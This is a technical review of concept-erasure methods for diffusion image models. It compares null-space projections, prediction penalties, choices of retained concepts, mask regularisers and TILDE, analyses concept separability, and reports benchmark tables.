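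In an example where all embeddings have length 1, the target has a similarity of 0.9 to a retained concept and 0.5 to an unlisted one. Without a bank, the unlisted concept's output changes by 0.5 times as much as the target's. With the retained concept in the bank, this spillover depends on how similar the unlisted and retained concepts are. It falls to 0.26 if their similarity is 0.5, but rises to 1.68 if their similarity is 0.2, so the unlisted concept's output changes more than the target's.

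The number of concepts in the bank matters less than how close they are to the target. The next table shows how much larger the edit must be than it would be with an empty bank. In the table, unrelated concepts are random directions in a 768-dimensional space, but real text embeddings are more similar to each other than random directions are.

| Retained bank | Target's squared length outside the bank | Size of the edit |
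|---|---|---|
| 10 unrelated concepts | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 100 unrelated concepts | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| 700 unrelated concepts | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| 1 concept with similarity 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 1 concept with similarity 0.99 | 0.02 | 7.1 |

One closely related concept restricts an edit more than a hundred unrelated ones. CARE's tests are consistent with this. When Upman and colleagues varied the bank from two to ten concepts, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee, the erasure target, stayed between 16.4 and 18.0. But with a bank of concepts related to him, it rose from 17.2 to 22.9, which means that much less of him was erased. Upman and colleagues explain that such a bank absorbs the features that identify the target, but this doesn't explain why it also preserved Tom Cruise less well, with an FID of 10.0 instead of 6.5. The test covers one target, one retained celebrity and one random seed.

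By contrast, the double-projections paper recommends a small bank of concepts close in meaning to the target, because earlier work found that erasing a concept mainly affects its neighbours. Such a bank weakens the erasure in CARE, which subtracts only what lies outside the bank. DP enlarges the edit until the target reaches its replacement, so the erasure stays complete but does more damage to concepts outside the bank. The DP paper's main tests would not detect this damage, because they check only the concepts in the bank.

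PARSE's retained bank contains about 40,000 tokens on average, and Saha and colleagues state that the projection leaves every direction in the bank's span unchanged. But the value vectors come from text embeddings with 768 dimensions, so 40,000 of them almost certainly span every available direction. If the projection protected all of these directions exactly, PARSE would have nothing left to erase. Since PARSE does erase its targets, it must protect some directions only approximately, perhaps because the implementation drops the weakest ones.

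## What is gained by penalising changes in the model's predictions?

A *prediction penalty* applies to the output of the whole network, whereas the null-space and projection methods protect the output of individual layers. The penalty adds to the training loss the squared difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for a retained prompt. This works whichever layers the developer tunes, including those that take image features as input, for which SepME's linear equation provides no guarantee.

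For a small weight increment $\Delta\theta$, the prediction changes almost linearly, so the penalty for a retained prompt $r$ is roughly

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,r,t)\|^2 \;\approx\; \|J_r\,\Delta\theta\|^2 \;=\; \Delta\theta^\top J_r^\top J_r\,\Delta\theta$$

where $J_r$ holds the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. A plain weight penalty charges the same for every direction, while this one charges only for directions that change the prediction. It extends the term $\mu\,\|r\,\Delta W\|^2$ from the two-embedding example to the whole network. Elastic weight consolidation uses roughly the diagonal of $J_r^\top J_r$ and so ignores how weights act together. A prediction penalty takes the full matrix into account, and the developer never has to calculate it.

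The drawback is that $J_r$ is specific to one prompt, one noisy image and one denoising step. A null-space edit to the key and value layers holds for every image, because those layers take only text as input. A prediction penalty checks only the samples that come up in training, so an edit can pass every check and still change the output for an untested prompt. Each check also takes a pass through both the edited network and a frozen copy of the original, so checking many prompts is slow. The result therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer checks.

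### Holding the empty prompt still

The shortest possible list contains only the blank prompt. Hong and colleagues built *All but One* around it, starting from the guided prediction that the sampler uses:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t) + \gamma\,\Delta_\theta(c)$$

The first part is the same for every prompt, and only the second depends on the concept. To change what the model draws for a target $c$, it should be enough to change the concept difference and leave the first part alone. With $c'$ for the replacement concept, the problem becomes

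$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\gamma\,\Delta_\theta(c) - \gamma\,\Delta_{\theta_0}(c')\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing,t) \text{ for all } x_t, t$$

Nobody can check the constraint for every noisy image, so Hong and colleagues turn it into a penalty with a fixed strength $\lambda$:

$$L = \gamma^2\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)] - \Delta_{\theta_0}(c')\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big\|^2$$

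The first term depends on the difference between two predictions, so without the stop-gradient operator sg, training could reduce the loss by moving the empty-prompt prediction and leaving the target's prediction unchanged. Even with sg, the empty-prompt prediction can still drift through the shared weights, as in SDD, and the second term has to limit this.

If both terms reach zero, the edited model's prediction for $c$ equals the original model's prediction for $c'$. Concept Ablation has the same goal, so it differs from *All but One* mainly in what it protects during training. Concept Ablation trains on images of the anchor, while *All but One* penalises changes in the empty-prompt prediction.

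Hong and colleagues also found that using a whole replacement concept can bring in unwanted associations, such as war and violence when "guns" replaces "bubble guns". In most of their experiments, they therefore kept only the largest entries of the replacement's guidance signal and added these to the target's original concept difference.

The main test, published in 2024, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 200 training steps. The table shows the score from NudeNet, a nudity detector, and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the edited and original models' images for 1,000 random objects. The paper labels the NudeNet column as a percentage in its table but describes it as a confidence score in the text.

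| Method | NudeNet score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | – |
| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.45 | 0.657 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.66 | 0.476 |
| All but One | 0.33 | 0.762 |

*All but One* preserved the images best, but it erased much less nudity than ESD and SDD. Almost half of the original nudity score remained, compared with about 6 percent after ESD. It did better than Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not on both preservation and erasure.

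The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In sample images for values from 0 to 1.5, a stronger penalty kept the layout closer to the original but weakened the erasure, and at 1.5 it outweighed the erasing signal. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, which used $\lambda = 5$. To test the model edited without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), Hong and colleagues added noise to a real photograph and let the model denoise it. This removed nudity from the photograph even with a blank prompt, so the erasure had spread to the empty-prompt prediction, which contributes to every image.

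The method had trouble with painting styles. Depending on the penalty, it either removed most styles about equally or barely removed the target. The penalty measures changes in the model's predictions only for the blank prompt, which carries little information about how Monet differs from Van Gogh.

### Adding the penalty to seven methods

The nudity test compares whole methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalty. In *CoreUnlearn*, Zhao and colleagues test this more directly by running seven earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without a penalty on changes in the empty-prompt prediction. In all the runs, they tuned only attention layers and used no retained prompt except the empty one. UCE, for example, presumably ran without its usual list of retained concepts, so the figures show what the penalty adds, not each method's best performance.

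Each cell in the table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, first without the penalty and then with it. The original model scores 90.5 on objects and 98.9 on styles. RECE is a later closed-form method related to UCE.

| Method | Erased objects | Retained objects | Erased styles | Retained styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 30.2 → 30.5 | 84.5 → 84.4 | 30.6 → 26.6 | 55.1 → 84.8 |
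| SDD | 14.5 → 9.4 | 74.2 → 82.1 | 16.5 → 10.0 | 84.3 → 91.3 |
| ESD | 9.2 → 15.2 | 81.4 → 83.8 | 13.9 → 7.0 | 92.4 → 94.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 12.4 → 7.2 | 75.7 → 82.9 | 25.8 → 21.6 | 85.9 → 93.3 |
| UCE | 3.3 → 1.9 | 72.6 → 76.8 | 12.8 → 9.1 | 82.0 → 89.5 |
| RECE | 7.2 → 9.1 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 9.0 → 10.8 | 83.2 → 90.2 |
| All but One | 23.9 → 32.1 | 78.2 → 83.1 | 4.7 → 15.9 | 79.5 → 94.1 |

Retention improves in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception is Forget-Me-Not on objects, where little changes. The average gain is about 4 points for objects and 11 for styles, or about 8 for styles if Forget-Me-Not's large gain is excluded.

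The effect on erasure is mixed. For objects, erasure improves with SDD, Concept Ablation and UCE and gets worse with ESD, RECE and All but One. For styles, it improves with five methods and gets worse with RECE and All but One. Averaged over all seven methods, accuracy on the erased concepts changes little, from 14.4 to 15.1 percent for objects and from 16.2 to 14.4 percent for styles. All but One already includes such a penalty, so its baseline figures presumably come from a version without it. As in the nudity test, its retention improves and its erasure weakens.

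It may seem surprising that checking a blank prompt helps other concepts at all. Part of the reason is classifier-free guidance. At a common guidance strength of 7.5, the sampler uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = 7.5\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t) - 6.5\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)$$

If an edit shifts the empty-prompt prediction by a vector $e$ and leaves the prediction for $r$ unchanged, the guided prediction for $r$ still shifts by $-6.5\,e$. An equal shift in the prediction for $r$ would change the guided prediction slightly more, by $7.5\,e$, but would affect only that prompt, whereas a shift in the empty-prompt prediction affects every guided image. Prompt embeddings also overlap, through the shared start token and the padding, so an edit that preserves the empty-prompt prediction is likely to have little effect on part of every other prompt.

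The improvement in SDD's erasure probably has a different cause. SDD's reference is the current model's own empty-prompt prediction, and the penalty keeps that prediction from changing. ESD takes its reference from a frozen copy, so it has less to gain from the penalty. With the penalty, ESD's erasure got worse for objects but improved for styles, so a changing reference can't be the whole explanation.

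### Changing one component and holding three

*CoreUnlearn* also proposes its own method, which looks for a new prediction for the target that is much closer to the original than an anchor's prediction would be, but different enough that a classifier no longer recognises the concept. Zhao and colleagues expect this smaller change to cause less spillover. To find the new prediction, they split the target's concept difference into four components and try to change only the one that identifies the concept.

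A small encoder turns the concept difference into four vectors, and a decoder turns these into four components that should add up to the original difference. The components differ in how they respond to a new random noise image and to random noise added to the text embedding.

| Component | New image noise | Changed text | During erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | Stable | Held |
| 2 | Stable | Changes | Pushed away |
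| 3 | Changes | Stable | Held |
| 4 | Changes | Changes | Held |

To enforce this sorting during training, Zhao and colleagues encode the concept difference for two noise images and swap the first two vectors between the encodings. If those vectors don't depend on the image noise, the swap should leave the decoder's output unchanged. A second swap, of the first and third vectors, does the same for changes in the text. A reconstruction loss ensures that the four components still add up to the whole.

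The erasure then changes the model's cross-attention weights. With $d_j$ for the change in component $j$, the loss is

$$\lambda\,(d_1 + d_3 + d_4) - d_2 + \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,\varnothing,t)\|$$

with $\lambda = 10$. The minus sign pushes the second component away from its original value, and the last term is the empty-prompt penalty. The 3 percent stopping rule described earlier applies to this second component.

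All this assumes that the features that identify a concept stay the same when the image noise changes and change when the text does. Zhao and colleagues call this assumption empirical. It is plausible for "Van Gogh", whose style should appear in every picture the prompt produces. But the features of "painting" would pass the same test, since they also appear in every picture and disappear when noise replaces the text, so the swaps don't separate a concept from its broader category.

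They also don't force anything into the second component. If the fourth vector carried all the information and the decoder ignored the other three, the output would be right after every swap and the reconstruction could be perfect. Only the limited size of each vector makes this harder.

The evidence for the sorting is therefore experimental. Zhao and colleagues tried erasing with each of the four components. Changing the second or third preserved other concepts best, but changing the third left more of the target recognisable, which supports their choice of the second. However, all four versions removed much of the target. If the second component alone identified the concept, changing the others should have left it intact.

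Another test varied the strength of the text noise used to train the encoder while erasing Picasso. At every setting, including no noise, between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of his images stayed recognisable. Accuracy on the retained styles rose from 86.1 percent without text noise to 91.0 percent at the highest setting. The sorting by text therefore seems to improve retention by a few points, and the erasure doesn't depend on it.

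In the main tests, CoreUnlearn left 9.4 percent of erased objects recognisable and kept 87.8 percent accuracy on the others. Concept Ablation with the empty-prompt penalty erased slightly better, but its accuracy on the other objects was five points lower. For styles, CoreUnlearn left 7.9 percent recognisable and kept 95.6 percent accuracy, while ESD with the penalty left 7.0 percent recognisable and kept 94.3 percent accuracy. So for styles, a standard method with one extra loss term does almost as well as CoreUnlearn, which has four components.

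The stopping point matters here, as it did for G-CiRs. When the target was nudity, the detector found 815 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 227 after CoreUnlearn with the default limit of 3 percent. Raising the limit to 6 percent reduced this to 80, close to RECE's 76, while accuracy on ImageNet categories fell from 53.6 to 52.1 percent, compared with 54.9 percent for the original model. On Stable Diffusion 2, CoreUnlearn left 31.4 percent of erased styles recognisable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a shallow erasure remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts, written or optimised to bring the concept back.

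### Distant concepts or close ones?

A developer who wants to check more than the blank prompt has to decide where the extra checks should go. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* draws retained concepts at random from the text encoder's space and penalises changes in the predictions for them. Its name for the small module that it trains for each target is a semi-permeable membrane, or SPM. The probability of drawing a concept $r$ depends on its similarity to the target $c$:

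$$P(r) \;\propto\; \big(1-|\cos(r,c)|\big)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a concept with a similarity of 0.2 to the target is eight times as likely to be sampled as one with a similarity of 0.9. With $\alpha = 2$, it is 64 times as likely. The rule prevents the penalty from working against the erasure. If "Snoopy the dog" were sampled as a retained concept, the model would have to draw Snoopy for one prompt and avoid him for another. But the rule also gives little protection to similar concepts that the model should keep, such as another cartoon character.

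The paper tests this by erasing Snoopy. The table's second column shows how well images for "Snoopy" match his name according to CLIP, where lower means more thorough erasure. The other columns give the FID between the edited and original models' images, where lower means less change.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse | SpongeBob | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | – | – | – | – |
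| ESD | 44.5 | 129.1 | 113.9 | 45.9 | 55.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.8 | 110.9 | 79.5 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.6 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 75.7 | 47.4 |
| SPM | 55.5 | 28.4 | 30.8 | 10.1 | 7.4 |

SPM changed every retained concept much less than the other methods did, and it erased Snoopy more thoroughly than all of them except ESD. After SPM, CLIP matched only 20 percent of the images more closely to the replacement concept than to Snoopy, compared with 78 percent after ESD. With SPM, the two cartoon characters changed about four times as much as the legislator. That fits the sampling rule, although concepts similar to the erased one also tend to change more without it. We can't attribute the low values to the penalty alone, because SPM also adjusts each module's strength to the prompt.

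Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put the checks close to the target instead. To see where the damage occurs, they first took 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, erased one class at a time by mapping it to the blank prompt, and counted how often a classifier still recognised the others. Strong damage was mostly confined to the erased class's own group. The main exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which suffered from almost any erasure. The original model drew these recognisably only about 60 percent of the time.

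They then kept the target fixed and varied its replacement. A synonym caused the least damage but failed to erase the target. An unrelated concept did about as much damage as the blank prompt. The best choice was a closely related concept that looks different, such as another breed of spaniel for "English springer" or a moving van for a garbage truck.

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a replacement during training. For a target $c$ and a replacement $a$, it solves

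$$\min_\theta\;\max_a\;\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(a)\|^2\Big]$$

leaving out the noisy image and the step for brevity. The replacement appears in both terms. In the first it is what the target should turn into, and in the second it is the retained concept whose prediction should not change. The search over $a$ makes both terms as large as possible. A synonym would make the first term small, so the search avoids it. The second term is largest for the concept that the edit has changed most so far, which is usually a close relative. Training then repairs the damage to that concept, and the search moves on to the next.

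The first term alone would favour replacements that look nothing like the target, so the balance depends on $\lambda$. To make the search practical, Bui and colleagues let $a$ be a weighted mixture of concepts from a vocabulary and adjust the weights by gradient steps. When the target was nudity, the search passed through concepts such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

Bui and colleagues tested object erasure by erasing five of the ten Imagenette classes at once and keeping the other five. The first column gives the share of images in which the erased class was not among the classifier's top five predictions. The second gives the share in which a retained class was among them.

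| Method | Erased, top five | Retained, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100 | 49.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1 | 79.9 |
| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

AGE retained almost as much as the original model and erased slightly less than four of the other methods did. The closest competitor, Adversarial Preservation, is an earlier method from the same group. On the stricter measure, which counts only the classifier's first guess, AGE kept 73.6 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for the original model and 55.2 percent for Adversarial Preservation.

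However, the Imagenette classes, which include a fish, a church and a parachute, have little in common, so this test doesn't show how well AGE protects the closely related concepts that its search is meant to find. AGE's advantage was smaller in the test with five artists. It kept the other artists' styles slightly better than Adversarial Preservation (a CLIP score of 30.45 against 30.13) but erased the target less thoroughly (22.44 against 21.57). AGE is also slow, taking 91 minutes per erasure in the double-projections comparison.

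### Protecting part of the image

Erasure can cause unwanted changes in images of the target as well as in images from retained prompts, because an image of the target also contains things that should stay, such as the road under a car. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses the target's location in the image to decide what to protect. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Together, the erasers have 0.37 percent as many parameters as the denoising network.

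The eraser learns from ESD's loss. To find where the target is, Huang and colleagues average the attention maps of its tokens over several layers and mark every position above a threshold. With $M$ for the resulting mask, which is 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and $o^l$ for the eraser's output in layer $l$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|o^l\odot(1-M)\|^2$$

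This penalty applies to whatever the eraser adds outside the marked region. It acts on features inside the network rather than on the final noise prediction, but it serves the same purpose. It needs no retained prompts. It directly protects the background in images of the target, and other prompts benefit only if an eraser that has learned to act locally also stays inactive when the target is absent.

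Huang and colleagues tested this by erasing each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with different parts of the method switched on. The last two rows use adversarial training, which searches for prompt embeddings that bring the erased class back and trains the eraser against them. The columns show how often a detector found the class described in a paraphrased prompt, for the erased class and for the others. The original model scores 87.9 percent on both.

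| Version | Erased class, paraphrased | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser only | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| With mask penalty | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| With adversarial training | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| With both | 17.6 | 82.1 |

The mask penalty raised retention by 2.4 points without adversarial training and by 5.9 points with it. It also made the erasure more thorough in both cases, perhaps because the eraser learned to respond to the object rather than the rest of the scene. For comparison, UCE kept 81.6 percent on the retained classes but left the erased class recognisable for 42.4 percent of paraphrased prompts.

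A mask is less useful for erasing a style. Van Gogh's brushwork covers the whole canvas, so an accurate mask would leave nothing outside it to protect. Even for objects, the penalty allows any change inside the mask, including changes to features that a car shares with a truck.

### Which model should the result resemble?

Except for the mask, all these penalties use the original model as the standard for retained concepts. But the original model can draw the target even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For example, a prompt for "a famous painting of a starry night" may well produce a Van Gogh. If Van Gogh is the target and that prompt is on the retained list, a prediction penalty pushes the model to keep producing the Van Gogh.

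George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, take a different model as the ideal, one that a developer has trained from scratch without the target's images. Such a model would still respond to the starry-night prompt, but with other paintings. Training one for every request would defeat the purpose of erasure, so George and colleagues use it as a standard for evaluation and train towards an approximation. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to the original model's while containing little of the target. With $p_0(x \mid y)$ for the original model's distribution of images $x$ given a prompt $y$, the solution is

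$$p^*(x\mid y) = \frac{p_0(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

Here $E(x)$ measures how strongly an image shows the target, $\beta$ sets the strength of the erasure, and $Z(y)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose that 60 percent of the original model's images for a prompt are in Van Gogh's style, 30 percent are other paintings and 10 percent are photographs. If $e^{-\beta E}$ is 0.01 for the Van Gogh images and 1 for the rest, the new shares are about 1.5, 73.9 and 24.6 percent. Other paintings still outnumber photographs by three to one. No anchor is needed, because the original model determines what replaces the target. A prediction penalty on the same prompt would keep the Van Gogh share near 60 percent.

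As $\beta$ grows without limit, the formula gives the same result as the ideal model would if networks reproduced their training data exactly. Removing every Van Gogh from the data would then set his share to zero and leave the proportions among the other images unchanged. Real networks also generalise from their data, so a model that never saw Van Gogh might draw other painters a little differently too, which the formula can't capture.

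George and colleagues measure $E$ with CLIP. They calculate an image's similarity to short descriptions of the target and set $E$ to zero below a threshold $\tau$, so that images with only a vague resemblance keep their probability. When they erased Pikachu without a threshold, he disappeared completely, but accuracy fell to 8 percent on related concepts and 49 percent on general concepts. With $\tau = 0.22$, 99 percent of the images no longer showed him, and accuracy was 76 percent on related concepts and 88 percent on general concepts.

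The model has to reach this distribution by changing its denoising steps. For each step, the training loss compares the two models' scores, the gradients of the log-probability of the next, less noisy image:

$$\|\nabla\log p_\theta - \nabla\log p_{\theta_0} - h\|^2$$

Both models add the same amount of random noise at a step, so the difference between their scores is proportional to the difference between their noise predictions. When $h = 0$, the loss is an ordinary prediction penalty up to a scale factor. The correction $h$ is the sum of a small learned term and the gradient of $-E$, evaluated on the model's current guess at the finished image. If that guess shows Pikachu, $h$ steers the prediction away from him. If the guess scores below the threshold, the gradient is zero and the loss pulls the prediction back towards the original model's. Whether a step should change therefore depends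 on what the image shows, whatever the prompt.

George and colleagues tested the method on objects, characters and styles, with a vision-language model as the judge. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of images without the target, and "related" is the accuracy on closely related concepts. FADE, where lower is better, measures the distance to a model without the concept and is given only for the styles. The Scissorhands method resets the weights that most influence the target and then retrains the model.

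| Method | Objects, forgotten | Related | Characters, forgotten | Related | Styles, forgotten | Related | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, cross-attention | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 200 |
| UCE | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 138 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 152 |
| Scissorhands | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 150 |
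| TILDE | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 130 |

For characters and styles, TILDE did slightly better than Concept Ablation on both measures. For objects, it erased far more but preserved related concepts less well. George and colleagues attribute this to the closer ties between objects and their related concepts.

TILDE also has the best FADE, but this measure doesn't separate good edits from bad ones here. UCE scores 138 even though 71 percent of its images still showed the style. Scissorhands scores 150 even though only 17 percent of its images for related concepts and 30 percent for general ones were still correct. The claim that TILDE comes closest to a model without the concept therefore depends on a small lead in a measure that barely penalises either failure.

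Although TILDE judges the images themselves, it still benefits from a well-chosen list of prompts to retain. By default, it trains only on prompts for the target, so how well it preserves the model's output on other prompts depends on the weights they share with the target. For Pikachu, adding general retained prompts raised accuracy on related concepts from 76 to 82 percent, and adding related ones raised it to 84 percent, while the erasure remained as good as before.

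## What must be true for a concept to be separable?

A penalty or a constraint can find a selective edit only if one exists, and whether one exists depends on the images as well as the network. If the features that make a picture a Van Gogh change with its subject, no single correction removes his style from every subject. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) defines this idea formally as causal separability. Its theory was developed for image editing, but it concerns the same noise predictions that concept erasure changes.

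### Concepts as variables, prompts as distributions

Wang and colleagues start with a person who looks at an image, notes what is worth mentioning and writes it down as a caption. A concept is any variable that this person could take into account, such as sex (male or female) or style (Cubism, Fauvism and others). The colour of one pixel is not a concept in this sense.

A prompt corresponds to a probability distribution over these values. "A woman" puts all the probability on one sex, while "a person" divides it between two. For two concept variables $z$ and $w$, the prompt has a distribution $Q(z,w)$, and the images $y$ that fit it have the probability $\sum_{z,w} p(y\mid z,w)\,Q(z,w)$. To represent the prompt, Wang and colleagues use the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of this probability:

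$$s[Q](y) = \nabla_y \log \sum_{z,w} p(y\mid z,w)\,Q(z,w)$$

The noise prediction estimates this gradient up to a constant factor. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline distribution gives the *centred score*, $\bar s[Q]$. If the baseline is the empty prompt, the centred score equals the concept difference up to the same factor, so the theory applies directly to SepME's representation of a concept.

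### When concepts add up

A representation is *arithmetically composable* for two concepts if each contributes its own term whenever a prompt sets them independently, so that $Q(z,w) = Q_Z(z)\,Q_W(w)$:

$$\bar s[Q_Z Q_W] = \bar s_Z[Q_Z] + \bar s_W[Q_W]$$

The first term always lies in one vector space and the second in another. Changing the style then changes only the style term.

Causal separability is a condition on the images themselves. It requires that an image consist of three parts, $y = g(y_Z, y_W, \xi)$, where $g$ is invertible and differentiable and

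$$p(y_Z, y_W, \xi \mid z, w) = p(y_Z\mid z)\;p(y_W\mid w)\;p(\xi)$$

An artist could then draw each concept's features without knowing the other concept's value, and combine both with the unrelated part $\xi$.

Causal separability implies arithmetic composability, and the proof is short. Rewriting the probability of an image in terms of its parts gives

$$p(y\mid z,w) = p(y_Z\mid z)\;p(y_W\mid w)\;p(\xi)\;|J(y)|$$

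where $J$ is the determinant that accounts for the change of variables. Averaging over independent distributions of $z$ and $w$ keeps this a product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The terms for $\xi$ and $J$ depend on neither concept, so they disappear when the baseline's score is subtracted.

Changing $z$ from one value to another therefore changes the score by the same vector for every $w$, so a single correction for each noisy image would remove a style from portraits and landscapes alike. The correction can still differ between noisy images. Wang and colleagues point out that the argument requires the images to be causally separable at every noise level.

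If a concept $z$ has $L$ possible values, its space at a given noisy image has at most $L-1$ dimensions. The score for a mixture of values is a weighted average of the scores for the pure values, so the differences from one reference value span the whole space. Sex, treated as having two values, needs one direction, which can be found with two prompts. A concept made up of simpler ones can need far fewer than $L-1$ directions. If style consists of independent attributes with $L_1, \dots, L_K$ values, the limit is $\sum_k (L_k-1)$. For example, four palettes, three kinds of brushstroke and three textures give 36 styles, which need at most seven dimensions.

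So few dimensions make it easy to edit style as a whole but hard to erase one style alone. In this example, a linear edit of the score that leaves eight suitably chosen styles unchanged leaves all 36 unchanged, including the target. Causal separability doesn't guarantee that Van Gogh can be separated from Picasso, because it relates two different variables, such as style and subject, and these are two values of the same variable.

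Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the separation of style from subject. They edited Stable Diffusion's predictions by replacing the part of one prompt's score inside the style subspace with the same part of a second prompt's score. Ten people ranked the results for 49 unusual combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque style. The raters preferred this method in 47.6 percent of cases, a plain prompt in 16.2 percent, and an older method that adds the whole style score in 16.4 percent. They rejected all three in the rest.

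Restricting the edit to a subspace also mattered in a test on a portrait of a king. Negative prompting, which subtracts the whole score for "male", left the king male, while an edit within the sex subspace changed him into a woman. ESD trains a model towards a similar subtraction of the whole concept difference, so it too can affect other features associated with the target prompt.

### Deer, humans and antlers

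Wang and colleagues give species (deer or human) and sex as an example of two concepts that are not causally separable. Fur and a snout show the species in an image. But no part of the image shows sex independently of species, because male deer have antlers and men don't.

A small calculation makes the problem visible. It is the author's own and reduces an image to three features, fur, antlers and a beard.

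| Species | Female | Male | Change from female to male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Human | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

If the features have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the score for each row and sex is the listed vector minus the noisy image, divided by $\sigma^2$. Changing the sex therefore changes the score along the antler axis for deer and along the beard axis for humans. These directions are perpendicular, so an edit that removes maleness from deer does not affect men.

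Wang and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion. They calculated a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", then tried to use it to make the nurse in "a portrait of a nurse" male, but the nurse's sex didn't change. A direction calculated from "a man" and "a woman" did work on people. It produced portraits of both male and female mathematicians, whereas the unedited portraits almost always showed men.

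The theory predicts this failure, but the evidence is one example with a few sample images. "Buck" has other meanings, so poorly chosen prompts could also have contributed.

### A painter's style and a person's identity

Wang and colleagues don't apply their definition to erasure, so what follows is the author's reasoning.

A painter's style is roughly separable from the subject, since we can imagine a motorway in Van Gogh's colours and brushwork. But his brushstrokes also depend on what he paints, with long swirls in a sky and short strokes across a face, so part of his style can't be described without reference to the subject.

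The choice of prompt is a second difficulty. "Van Gogh" makes sunflowers and cypresses more likely as well as his style, so style and subject are not independent in the prompt's distribution. Its concept difference therefore includes sunflowers, and an erasure that reverses this difference steers the model away from both sunflowers and the brushwork. Comparing "sunflowers by Van Gogh" with "a painting of sunflowers" would isolate the style better.

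A person's identity is roughly separable from clothing and background. It is less separable from age and expression, because a smile or thirty extra years change each face differently. Identity also completely determines some concepts, such as sex. All pictures of Bruce Lee show a man, so his sex never varies independently of his identity in the data. A developer who wants to remove only the identity has to define it as what remains after accounting for sex, age and other general features. CARE's weighting of the target's direction is one attempt to isolate that remainder.

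In both cases, the hardest concepts to protect are other values of the same variable, meaning other painters or other faces. Bui and colleagues likewise found that erasing an ImageNet class mainly damages other classes in its group.

### What erasure methods need in addition

Causal separability concerns images, but erasure methods change weights and embeddings. Each method therefore also relies on some of four further conditions.

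| Requirement | Methods that rely on it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The target's embedding is not a linear combination of the protected ones | SepME, DP | No edit satisfies the constraints |
| The retained set covers what matters | UCE, DP, CARE, PARSE, SPM | Concepts outside the set can change |
| The concept's direction is stable across prompts and denoising steps | CARE (prompts only), PARSE | The edit misses the target in some contexts |
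| Some layers take in text alone | SepME, UCE, DP, CARE, PARSE | An exact guarantee no longer covers every image |

**Linear independence** is a weaker requirement than dissimilarity. Very similar concepts still allow an exact edit if they are linearly independent, but the edit is larger, as in the two-embedding example.

This requirement is also unrelated to causal separability. Zhao and colleagues' null-space increments can erase "buck" and leave the exact prompt "man" unchanged, regardless of how sex and species interact in the images. Causal separability matters when an edit has to remove the target in every context and preserve combinations that aren't in the listed prompts.

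No one can verify that the retained concepts **cover** everything worth keeping. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose retained concepts during training and uses three per step. It asks for concepts clearly different in meaning from the target, which avoids accidentally protecting a synonym but leaves the concepts closest to the target without direct protection.

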